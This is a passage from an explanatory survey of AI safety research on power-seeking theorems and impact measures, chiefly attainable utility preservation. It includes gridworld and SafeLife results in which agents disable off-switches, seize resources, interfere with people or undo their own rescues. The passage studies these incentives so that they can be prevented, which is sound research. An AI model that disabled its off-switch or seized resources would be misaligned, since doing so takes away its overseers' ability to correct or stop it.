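where $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over goals $R$. The formula averages attainable utility over the goals, leaving out the score of the current state, and the fraction in front rescales the result so that it doesn't grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For example, an agent stuck in one state forever has attainable utility $R(s)/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves $\gamma R(s)/(1-\gamma)$, and the fraction turns this into $R(s)$.

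A simplified version of Pac-Man illustrates the argument. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he reaches a fork and can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. If each ending has a random score between 0 and 1, death has a power of 1/2 and the fork, with its choice of two endings, has a power of 2/3.

These figures depend on the distribution. If the only goal in $\mathcal{D}$ is to be dead, death has the most power of any state. To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues take any goal, shuffle its scores among the states in every possible way and count how many of the resulting goals favour each move. The table shows this for a goal that gives 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses the same scores for the same purpose.

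| Score for death | Score for cherry | Score for apple | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right is best in four of the six rows. In any row where death scores highest, swapping the scores of death and the cherry makes the cherry best, and swapping those of death and the apple makes the apple best. Each row where death is best therefore leads to two rows where going right is best, and no two swaps lead to the same row.

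The general theorems for optimal policies use the same kind of swap. One branch *contains a copy* of another if swapping the labels of some states turns everything the agent could do in the smaller branch into something it could do in the larger one. If the agent can enter the two branches only through its present choice, then at every discount rate, at least as many shuffled versions of any goal favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one. Similarly, states with more options have at least as much power for most shuffled distributions.

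Exact copies are rare in complicated environments, but Turner and colleagues also have a result for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. It applies more widely because only the states where such an agent ends up affect its average reward. For any given state, most goals, in the same counting sense, make it optimal for the agent not to stay there forever if it could settle in other states. An agent never leaves shutdown, so these agents tend to avoid it.

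The definition of power doesn't guarantee that optimal agents seek it. In one of the paper's examples, one move leads to a place with a power of 3/4, from which the agent can reach three end states. Another move leads to a place with a power of 2/3, from which it can reach only two of those three. The second move is still optimal with probability 2/3, because the first is a detour unless the extra end state is the best one.

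### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

No real system finds the best policy for every goal. Turner and Tadepalli therefore replace optimality with *retargetability*. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and returns the probability of each outcome. The procedure is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if some swap converts every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If there are $n$ such swaps, and different swaps never produce the same setting, at least $n$ times as many settings favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man table, $n$ is 2.

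A procedure doesn't need goals to meet this condition. For example, a rule whose setting is a number from 1 to 6 meets it if 1 sends Pac-Man to his death and every other number sends him to the fruit. A rule that sends him to his death on every setting does not. "Tends to seek power" here means only that most settings lead to the outcomes with more options, however the system works internally.

Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that is hard for AI because rewards are rare. Suppose an agent gets a fixed reward for each item it holds at the end. The first room contains a key, and a later room contains a sword. If training produces an agent that stays for the key, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping their values would make the agent leave to get the sword. The swap has this effect only if the training algorithm explores well enough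 to find the sword. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never gets an agent out of the first room, so swapping the values makes no difference. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that algorithms become more retargetable as they become more capable, because they are useful for their ability to learn many different tasks.

In his thesis, Turner concluded that, insofar as trained systems optimise the reward they were trained on, they will tend to seek power for most settings of that reward.

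### Do the theorems apply to real systems?

Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. Their theorems cover optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. They also acknowledge that they don't formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking disempowers other agents. This last limitation matters most here, because the theorems explain why an AI might keep its own options open, but it is still a conjecture that people would lose theirs as a result.

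Many of the objections concern the way the theorems count goals. They give each shuffled version of a goal equal weight, but designers don't choose goals by shuffling. If designers chose the first row of the Pac-Man table 90% of the time, Pac-Man would usually go left even though four of the six rows favour going right. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good goals, but reply that it may still be hard to find versions that don't reward harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim about designers that the theorems can't establish.

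The same problem arises with side effects. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies in a room with a vase tend not to break it straight away, because breaking it would reduce the agent's options. A reader objected that an agent has no reason to spare the vase if its goal ignores it. Turner and colleagues have in mind goals that score every arrangement of the room at random, which almost certainly score a whole vase differently from a broken one. The objection applies to the proxies that people write, since these usually leave the vase out.

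Another objection is that learned policies are not optimal. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues discuss an environment in which going right gives access to three end states, but reaching two of them requires finding one particular action among an astronomical number. A perfect agent has a power of 3/4 if it goes right and 2/3 if it goes left, where two end states are easy to reach. An agent that can't find the rare actions has a power of only 1/2 on the right, so it has more power if it goes left.

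In defence of the theorems, some training methods approach the optimal policy if run for long enough. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that, under mild conditions, such methods would show the same tendencies after a finite time. But a real training run may end well before that point, perhaps producing a system that is clever in many ways but has no large-scale goals.

Turner has since criticised his own paper for treating the training reward as the trained system's goal, which he considers a serious mistake. He also thinks optimal policies are a misleading way to think about alignment. In his view, these problems affect the retargetability paper less. He now thinks the theorems are informative about systems that plan using goals represented inside them, whatever reward shaped those goals. Others have replied that some systems do optimise their reward directly, usually citing AlphaZero, a game-playing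 program that searches for the moves most likely to win.

Philosophers have questioned the step from power-seeking to catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help agents achieve many goals from the claim that agents would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. An agent can also seek power, in Turner's sense, to benefit humanity or save the whales.

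This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the theorems as a proof of catastrophe. However, the bank example depends on the agent having those other values, and a narrow optimiser lacks some of them by definition. How severe the omissions will be remains in dispute. Thorstad expects capable systems to understand human morality too well for severe omissions. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly. Its answer was no, but a reply to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a system would do after intensive training on a measurable target.

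One of Thorstad's objections uses an example he calls Dreamland. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep in different ways and from which it can never leave. Dreamland has more options than the rest of the environment, so the theorems imply that most goals favour going there. If most goals do favour Dreamland, designers have an easy fix for the danger. But if they don't, because a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents do.

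A defender could answer that designers train AI systems on goals in the outside world, such as making profits or finding cures, and that Dreamland achieves none of these. I think this answer succeeds, but it replaces the count of all possible goals with a claim about which goals training produces.

Thorstad makes the same point about a man who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would give many more criminal versions of him. These possible versions don't make the man more likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, extends the criticism to a separate theorem by Benson-Tilsen and Soares. Thorstad also reports an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow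 that disempowering people may reduce an AI's options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

### When narrow pursuit leaves other goals intact

Some tasks give an AI little reason to affect anything else. An agent rewarded only for remaining where it started will stay there. Limiting the task also helps, but less than one might expect. Suppose an AI has to make exactly 100 paperclips, a modest plan succeeds 99% of the time, and seizing a guarded factory raises this to 99.9%. A strict maximiser would seize the factory to gain the extra 0.9 percentage points. An agent that accepts any plan with a 99% chance of success would not need to seize it.

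Weak optimisation can protect other goals even when the objective is a poor proxy for what people want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies fixed objectives that score outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them. It gives conditions under which almost any such objective leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot maximising a randomly chosen objective might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

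Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results. They assume that the current world is far better than one produced by pursuing a random objective, which seems reasonable. Finding the right limit for a real system is harder, because the designer has to stop before the damage starts.

Plentiful resources also reduce the conflict. Suppose people and an AI share 1,000 units of a resource, people's most demanding goal needs 100, and the AI's task can use at most 50. The AI can take all 50 without lowering anyone's attainable utility. But if its score keeps rising with every extra unit, the surplus only delays the conflict.

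Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, its power in the two states differs by at most $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount rate and scores lie between 0 and 1. At a discount rate of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. This limit applies to the agent that can take the step back, so people have the same protection only if they can undo the change themselves or get the AI to undo it.

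## How does attainable utility preservation measure lost ability?

A designer could tell a robot not to break a vase, but would then have to mention the carpet, the cat and everything else the robot might damage. Impact measures are meant to make this list unnecessary. They lower the agent's score for a task in proportion to how much each action changes the world. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures that change by how much the action affects the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Earlier proposals compared states of the world, or looked at which states the agent could still reach.

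### Earlier measures of impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed giving an AI the objective $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ is the score for the task, $R$ is the penalty for impact and $\mu$ is the penalty's weight. The penalty compares the world with the AI switched on to a world in which nobody ever switched it on. Two such worlds always differ, if only in the positions of a few atoms, so the comparison uses a long list of broad measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that, with millions or billions of these measurements, an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them.

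A list like this registers changes whether or not they matter to anyone, the fault Turner illustrates with his rearranged stars. Armstrong and Levinstein themselves also point out a practical difficulty. If people notice that the AI has done anything at all, the news might affect economic policy or the future of AI research. There may then be no value of $\mu$ that permits a useful action and still rules out a dangerous one.

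One of their alternatives, which came closer to AUP, takes a large set of utility functions and penalises the AI if switching it on changes the expected value of any of them. But it compares realised values, so it doesn't distinguish a goal that the AI has neglected from one that nobody can achieve any more.

Other researchers looked at what the agent could undo. The simplest rule of this kind penalises an agent for losing the ability to return to its starting state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that this penalty is the same whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred, because either makes the starting state unreachable. An agent that has to break eggs for an omelette has already incurred the full penalty, so the rule does not deter it from further damage, such as setting fire to the kitchen.

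Their replacement, *relative reachability*, considers every state the agent might want to reach. Write $\text{Reach}(s; x)$ for how easily the agent can get from state $s$ to state $x$. It equals 1 if the agent is already there, and shrinks by a discount factor for each step of the journey. If $s$ is the current state and $s'$ is the baseline state, the penalty is

$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(\text{Reach}(s'; x) - \text{Reach}(s; x),\ 0\big)$$

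which is the average loss of reachability over all $|\mathcal{S}|$ states.

Suppose a room contains three vases, which the agent can break but not mend. There are eight arrangements of whole and broken vases, and at first the agent can reach all of them. Without discounting, the formula gives a penalty of 0.5 after one breakage, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. The penalty rises with the damage, but each broken vase adds half as much as the one before. In a room with a hundred vases, an agent that had broken ten would add less than 0.001 to its penalty by breaking the other ninety.

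Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value. They acknowledge that the exact measure is impractical outside very small worlds, because it requires calculating how reachable every state is from every other.

### The AUP penalty

AUP replaces the states with goals. Turner proposed it in a 2018 forum post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, and *Conservative Agency* gives a simpler version. The designer supplies the main goal $R$ and a set of auxiliary goals $R_1, \dots, R_n$. For each auxiliary goal, the agent estimates a *Q-value*, $Q_{R_i}(s, a)$, which is the expected value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursuing $R_i$ as well as possible. This is the attainable utility of $R_i$ if the agent begins with that action. The available actions must include doing nothing, written $\varnothing$.

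The penalty adds up how far each Q-value differs between acting and doing nothing:

$$\text{Penalty}(s, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_{R_i}(s, a) - Q_{R_i}(s, \varnothing) \right|$$

The agent divides this by a scale, usually the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing:

$$\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{R_i}(s, \varnothing)$$

It then maximises the AUP reward, in which the weight $\lambda$ determines how much the penalty counts:

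$$R_{\text{AUP}} = R - \lambda \times \frac{\text{Penalty}}{\text{Scale}}$$

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still presents the method in essentially this form. The agent tracks how well it could achieve the auxiliary goals, but it never has to pursue them.

Suppose, as in the earlier box test, a robot can either push a crate into a corner or take a slightly longer detour. One auxiliary goal doesn't involve the crate, and the other requires it to be in the middle of the room. The numbers below are invented, and each route counts as a single action.

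| Option | Task reward | Q-values | Penalty | Penalty ÷ scale | AUP reward, λ = 0.2 | AUP reward, λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push the crate into the corner | 1 | 10, 2 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.920 | 0.732 |
| Take the detour | 0.9 | 10, 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.895 | 0.883 |

The scale is 10 + 10 = 20. Pushing the crate scores $1 - 0.4\lambda$ and the detour scores $0.9 - 0.025\lambda$, so the detour scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.27. When $\lambda$ exceeds 36, even the detour scores less than zero, so the robot stays where it is.

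AUP penalises lost ability but doesn't forbid it. Without the detour, the robot would push the crate into the corner at any $\lambda$ below 2.5. Krakovna and colleagues argue for a penalty instead of a strict rule because a rule against irreversible changes would also prevent an agent from making an omelette, however much someone wanted one.

### How the agent learns what it could do

In a small world, an agent can estimate these values by *Q-learning*, a standard method in which it keeps a table of estimates and corrects them with experience. Whenever it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in state $s'$, it makes the following correction for each auxiliary goal:

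$$Q_{R_i}(s,a) \leftarrow Q_{R_i}(s,a) + \alpha \left( R_i(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{R_i}(s',a') - Q_{R_i}(s,a) \right)$$

The expression in the large brackets is the difference between the value calculated from the latest step and the old estimate in the table, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of that difference that the agent adds to the old estimate. Suppose the old estimate is 6, the agent gets no reward for the step, the best Q-value in the new state is 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The value calculated from the step is then $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the estimate rises to 7.5.

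One step therefore improves the agent's estimates for every goal, including goals it isn't pursuing. The agent makes the same correction for the AUP reward, which it calculates from its current auxiliary estimates. That reward changes as the estimates improve, but Turner and colleagues prove that learning still converges with probability 1 if there are finitely many states and actions, the agent never stops exploring, and the corrections shrink at a suitable rate.

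The proof shows that the agent eventually learns the right values for its objective, but not that the objective is safe. It also does not guarantee safe behaviour during learning, since an agent may have to push crates into corners to find out that they get stuck there. Turner and colleagues limit their claims to what the agent does after learning.

### Which other goals should count?

Turner's original version used every goal that a computer program could score. No real agent could calculate that, but it let him prove a theorem called "no free attainable utility". Under this theorem, an action that changes how well the agent could achieve its main goal also changes how well the agent could achieve at least one other goal.

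Halving every score that the main goal assigns technically produces a different goal, whose attainable utility changes whenever the main goal's does. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent's actions affect any goal unlike its own.

*Conservative Agency* uses a small set of goals instead, which can be as crude as a random score for each state. Turner and colleagues expect this to work even if the set leaves out what people really want, because different abilities tend to rise and fall together. Spilt paint, for example, gets in the way of everything that needs a clean floor. An agent that can still achieve several arbitrary goals can therefore probably still achieve the right one. In their small test worlds, five random goals were enough.

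In the original post, Turner suspected that the content of the auxiliary goals would hardly matter for advanced agents, because nearly every goal becomes easier with more power. He suggested that a single goal might be enough, such as the agent's own main goal or a trivial goal that scores 1 whenever the agent is switched on.

The choice does affect which losses the penalty detects. Suppose the auxiliary goals give each arrangement of the three vases a random score between 0 and 1, and only the final arrangement counts. As with the forks in the branching tree, each breakage halves the number of outcomes left, so the best score the agent can reach falls on average from 0.89 to 0.80, 0.67 and 0.50. Breaking the last vase is now penalised most, whereas under relative reachability it was penalised least. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first ninety would lower the average best score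 by less than 0.001 in total.

If each vase had its own auxiliary goal, breaking any of them would incur the same penalty, but the designer would have to think of vases in advance. Turner and colleagues suggest a compromise for more complicated settings. Designers could first train a factory robot to handle vases, clean and make widgets, then use the Q-values from that training as the auxiliary set for a more ambitious task. The robot would be penalised for anything that affected its ability to do those jobs, and designers wouldn't have to list everything that could interfere with them.

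### Setting the scale, the weight and the discount rate

Attainable utility preservation divides the penalty by a scale because the units of a goal are arbitrary. If the designer multiplied every auxiliary score in the crate example by 100, the penalty for pushing the crate would rise from 8 to 800 and the scale from 20 to 2,000, so the ratio would still be 0.4.

Dividing by total ability doesn't correct for a constant added to the auxiliary scores. If the designer adds one that raises every Q-value by 90, the goals still favour the same behaviour and the penalty is still 8, but the scale rises to 200 and the ratio drops to 0.04. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem with another scale, the penalty for some mild reference action. Adding a constant to the scores changes neither penalty, and multiplying the scores changes both by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

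The original post used this second method. Its reference action was a signal to a device that makes one paperclip, and the designer set the agent's impact budget as a multiple of that action's impact. The agent could have enlarged this budget by making the reference action more disruptive, so Turner added a prohibitive penalty for any action the agent expected to have that effect.

The weight $\lambda$ loosely represents how much the designer distrusts the main goal. If completing the task ends the episode, the agent can't do anything afterwards, so every auxiliary Q-value drops to zero and the scaled penalty is 1. Completing a task worth 1 then yields $1 - \lambda$, so the agent never completes it if $\lambda$ is above 1.

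Turner and colleagues recommend choosing $\lambda$ by starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had considered the same procedure for $\mu$ and thought it unsafe. A designer might lower the weight a million times with no result, and the next reduction might skip the useful range and lead to dangerous behaviour.

Which of them is right depends on the options available. In the crate example, as a designer lowers $\lambda$ from a high value, the robot starts to take the detour at 36, long before pushing the crate into the corner becomes attractive. If there is no detour, the robot does nothing until $\lambda$ reaches 2.5, when it pushes the crate into the corner. People may also be tempted to keep raising the limit once an agent has proved useful. Turner accepted this objection from a reader of the original post, but preferred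 gradual increases to a method in which nobody knows beforehand how much impact the agent will have.

The penalty for ordinary movement also depends on the discount rate $\gamma$. If a move takes the agent one step further from everything its auxiliary goals require, each Q-value falls by a fraction $1 - \gamma$. The scaled penalty is then 0.1 at a discount rate of 0.9, but 0.004 at 0.996, the rate Turner and colleagues normally use. At low rates, an agent may avoid moving at all, even though every move is easy to reverse.

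### Why AUP penalises gains

Relative reachability counts only losses of ability, whereas AUP also counts gains. Although people have no objection to a robot becoming better at what they want, Turner and colleagues count gains because people also have to remain able to correct the robot.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* gives an example in which an agent believes there is a 95% chance that someone will shut it down. Each of its auxiliary goals scores 1 for being in a particular square. Disabling the off-switch would raise the attainable utility of each goal by 0.95, because the agent would keep working in the 95% of cases where it would otherwise have stopped. A measure that counted only losses would not penalise this. AUP, with a scale of 0.5 in this example, gives a penalty of 1.9, which is more than the main goal's maximum reward of 1. If the agent shut itself down, the penalty would be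 0.1, because it would give up the 5% chance of staying on. The agent therefore has a reason to let people decide whether to shut it down.

The same rule heavily penalises seizing resources. In the earlier example, where the AI took 6 units from people, AUP would penalise it for a change of 6 in its attainable utility for each auxiliary goal.

But AUP can't distinguish these gains from welcome ones. If a robot cleared some rubble and raised an auxiliary Q-value from 10 to 18, it would incur the same penalty as it would for jamming the crate in the corner. Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising gains as well as losses can impede desirable changes more than penalising losses alone. But in their off-switch tests with an inaction baseline, agents using relative reachability or AUP disabled the switch when the penalty ignored gains and left it working when the penalty included them.

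### Choosing a baseline

AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which is only one of the baselines that designers have considered.

The most obvious alternative is the *starting state*. An agent that uses it is penalised for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands, and so has a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues test for this behaviour, which researchers call *interference*, in a small simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer do anything that requires it. Agents penalised for departing from the starting state took the dish off the belt.

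The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to intervene.

AUP uses a baseline called *stepwise inaction*, which is what would happen if the agent did nothing instead of its latest action. Everything before that action stays the same, including how people have responded to the agent. Suppose an agent had thought a shutdown very unlikely, and then sees someone reach for the switch. Doing nothing now leads to shutdown, so from that moment AUP heavily penalises preventing it.

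Comparing single steps can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, it will break whether or not the agent acts. Similarly, suppose an agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. Waiting one step hardly reduces its attainable utility, because it can still disable the switch at the next. Turner and colleagues put the penalty for disabling the switch immediately at 1, whereas comparing it with being shut down would give a penalty of 250 (at a discount rate of 0.996). By their definitions, the penalty appears to be 0 rather than 1, because an agent that waits one step and then disables the switch is never off.

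Their solution is the *inaction rollout*. The agent uses a model of the world to predict what happens if it acts and then does nothing for several steps, and compares this with doing nothing throughout. If the action prevents the agent from being switched off, the agent is still on in the first prediction and off in the second, so the penalty is large. An agent that only learns a table of Q-values can't make this comparison because it has no model to predict with. Turner and colleagues compare the two predictions at a single later time, so their penalty leaves out anything that happens after that time. Krakovna and colleagues use a weighted average over all later times.

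Doing nothing isn't always a harmless default, either. If an AI is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Compared with crashing, spilling coffee in the car doesn't reduce what the AI can do, so the AI incurs no penalty for the spill. "Keep following the road" would be a better default, but Krakovna and colleagues think it is hard to define such defaults without referring to a particular task. This difficulty is one reason why a general definition of low impact remains elusive, to use Naiff and Goel's word from *Low-impact agency* (2023).

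### Undoing

The choice of baseline also determines whether an agent has a reason to reverse its own work. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt, and a robot gets a reward of 1 for taking it off the belt. If the robot had never acted, the vase would have broken, so under the inaction baseline the vase counts as an impact for as long as it stays intact.

Suppose the weighted penalty is 0.02 per step and 19 steps remain. If the robot leaves the vase in safety, it loses 0.38 and ends with 0.62. If it collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt after one step, it loses only 0.02 and ends with 0.98, but the vase then breaks. Krakovna and colleagues observed this behaviour, which the impact-measure literature calls "offsetting", when they tested the inaction baseline.

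Stepwise inaction removes this incentive. The robot receives a penalty once, when it takes the vase off the belt. After that, the vase stays safe if the robot does nothing, so putting it back would be a new change with its own penalty. More generally, according to the original post, penalties are never negative and the agent adds them up, so no later action can cancel an earlier penalty.

An agent could still prepare to make a later penalty smaller. For example, if its plan would provoke a large reaction from people, it might first dampen that reaction. Turner suggested a filter called *intent verification*, which heavily penalises any action that doesn't make the main goal more attainable than doing nothing would. He thought some form of this idea would probably prevent such preparation, but he didn't prove it.

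A more basic objection is that it is sometimes good for an agent to undo its effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to leave a house to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the agent incurs a penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the rollout predicts the breakage. It can't avoid this penalty without staying inside. Once it is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so the broken vase has become the default and the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. With the inaction baseline, it has a reason to do so, because the vase would have survived if the agent had stayed at home.

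The table shows what each baseline encourages in the three examples.

| Baseline | Customer about to eat the sushi | Vase rescued from the belt | Door left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi away | Leaves the vase safe | Closes the door |
| Inaction | Leaves the customer alone | Puts the vase back to break | Closes the door |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the customer alone | Leaves the vase safe | Leaves the door open |

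None of the baselines is right in all three cases. Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both bring the world closer to what it would have been without the agent. But people wanted the vase off the belt, whereas they had no wish for an open door, and a baseline contains no information about what people wanted.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend combining the inaction baseline with a better task reward. If the robot earned 1 for every step on which the vase was whole, instead of once for moving it, putting the vase back would lose it 1 per step to avoid a penalty of 0.02. They consider this reasonable, since the designer has to specify what the agent *should* do anyway. But the designer would have to describe the intended results fully, and the problem would return if the reward were given only once for completing a job, as many rewards are.

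### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

The same paper derives a close relative of AUP from a simple assumption. Side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. The agent therefore earns extra reward for how well it could perform an unknown future task from its current state:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s)$$

Each future task $i$ is to reach a particular state, and $F(i)$ is the probability of that task, which Krakovna and colleagues make equal for all states. The attainable utility $V_i^*(s)$ is $\gamma^{n}$ if the agent needs $n$ steps to reach that state from $s$. The weight $\beta$ has the same role as $\lambda$, and $D(s)$ is 1 if the current task ends in $s$ and $1 - \gamma$ otherwise. Breaking a vase lowers the reward because the agent can no longer put flowers in it.

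By itself, this reward encourages the agent to interfere. Many future tasks might involve the sushi, so the agent earns more by taking the dish from the customer. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary reference agent that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both agents could have completed it. If the real agent needs 3 steps and the reference agent needs 5, the credit at a discount rate of 0.9 is $0.9^5 = 0.59$ instead of $0.9^3 = 0.73$. If the reference agent could never complete the task, because the customer has eaten the sushi, the credit is zero whatever the real agent does.

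Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in a world without chance events, no behaviour earns more of this extra reward than the default policy, so the agent has no reason to interfere. In such a world, the reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability. Chance makes the comparison harder. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase on 10% of visits. The agent should leave the visitor alone on those visits and avoid breaking the vase on the other 90%, which requires knowing what would have happened on this visit. Krakovna and colleagues don't see how the agent could know this outside a simulation.

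The tests used small grid-based puzzles. The exact version of the method with a default policy avoided both side effects and interference in every puzzle it could run on, while the version without a default policy took the sushi every time. The exact method ran out of memory on the hardest puzzle, which had three boxes that the agent could jam against walls. On that puzzle, an approximate version that used a neural network caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent with no safeguard.

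The future-task method differs from AUP mainly in how it treats gains in ability. Credit for a future task can't exceed what the default policy would allow, so the method neither rewards nor penalises extra ability. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, the reference agent can't complete any future task, so the real agent loses no credit by disabling its off-switch.

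## Has attainable utility preservation worked in experiments?

In early tests from 2019 and 2020, attainable utility preservation (AUP) worked well in small puzzles and less consistently in a larger game. Researchers have since used parts of AUP in new methods, including one for supervising language models. Others have measured how often language-model agents cause side effects without such a safeguard.

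### The gridworld tests

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, used five *gridworlds*, tiny worlds made of squares. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, or does nothing. Each world offers a reward of 1 and contains one possible side effect:

- **Crate:** the shortest route to the goal jams a crate in a corner.
- **Person:** the agent may bump into someone pacing across its route.
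- **Off-switch:** the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables a switch.
- **Vase:** the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and the side effect is putting the vase back to break.
- **Pallet:** a pallet is on its way to a person, and the side effect is stopping it.

Causing the side effect subtracts 2 points from the agent's score, but the agent never observes this penalty. An agent therefore scores 1 if it completes the task without the side effect, −1 if it completes the task but causes the side effect, and 0 if it does nothing. In the off-switch world, the best possible score is 0 because the agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch.

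The full AUP agent had a perfect model of its world, planned nine steps ahead and used inaction rollouts. Its auxiliary goals were 30 random scorings of the states, and λ was 0.67. Turner and colleagues compared it with relative reachability, an agent that had no penalty, and versions of the AUP agent that each changed one design choice.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
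| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, penalty for losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

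The table supports AUP's baseline and its penalty on gains more strongly than its use of goals in place of states. Relative reachability failed two tests, but Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five if it used AUP's baseline and penalised gains as AUP does. They also mention that it already passes the vase test if it doesn't discount distant states.

Turner and colleagues trained the version without a model on 6,000 practice episodes and varied its settings. In the crate world, it caused damage when λ was small. It left the off-switch alone only when λ was above 1, but then it never finished a task that ends at a goal square, so no single λ was right for every world. The best discount rate in the crate world was about 0.996. Lower rates made the penalty for ordinary movement high, and rates closer to 1 made the auxiliary values harder to learn.

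### A single auxiliary goal in SafeLife

The gridworlds had only dozens of states, and each was built around a single hazard. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a much harder test and wrote that AUP needed further research before anyone could apply it to large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent walks around the grid creating and destroying cells, and it can disturb a moving pattern just by approaching it.

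In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) rewarded agents for building grey cells or removing red ones and gave no reward for anything to do with green cells. They measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have been arranged if the agent had done nothing.

SafeLife has billions of states, so a goal that gave each one a random score would have been almost impossible to learn. Instead, the agent acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number. That number, which nobody chose to represent green cells or anything else, became the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal, then 3.9 million learning the task with the AUP penalty as λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

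One comparison agent was trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, and had no penalty. Another was given a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state.

| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | Simple penalty compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells | Higher | 28% | Less reward, also few side effects |
| Build grey cells among more green ones | Lower | 63% | Less reward, fewer side effects |
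| Build grey cells while others appear at random | 11% higher | 39% | Usually no reward at all |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% | Less reward, far fewer side effects |

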